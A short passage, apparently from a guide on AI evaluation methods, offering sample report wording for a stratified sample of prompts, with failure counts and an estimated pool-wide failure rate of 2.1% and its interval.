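For the stratified design, the report could read: "We drew 137 prompts uniformly at random from a cluster of 500 and 363 from the other 9,500 in the pool. We fixed both sample sizes in advance and ran each prompt once. In the cluster, 44 prompts failed, all in the same way. Outside it, two failed, each in a different way. People confirmed all 46 failures. The estimated failure rate for a prompt drawn uniformly from the pool is 2.1%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 4.2% from exact intervals for the two groups."
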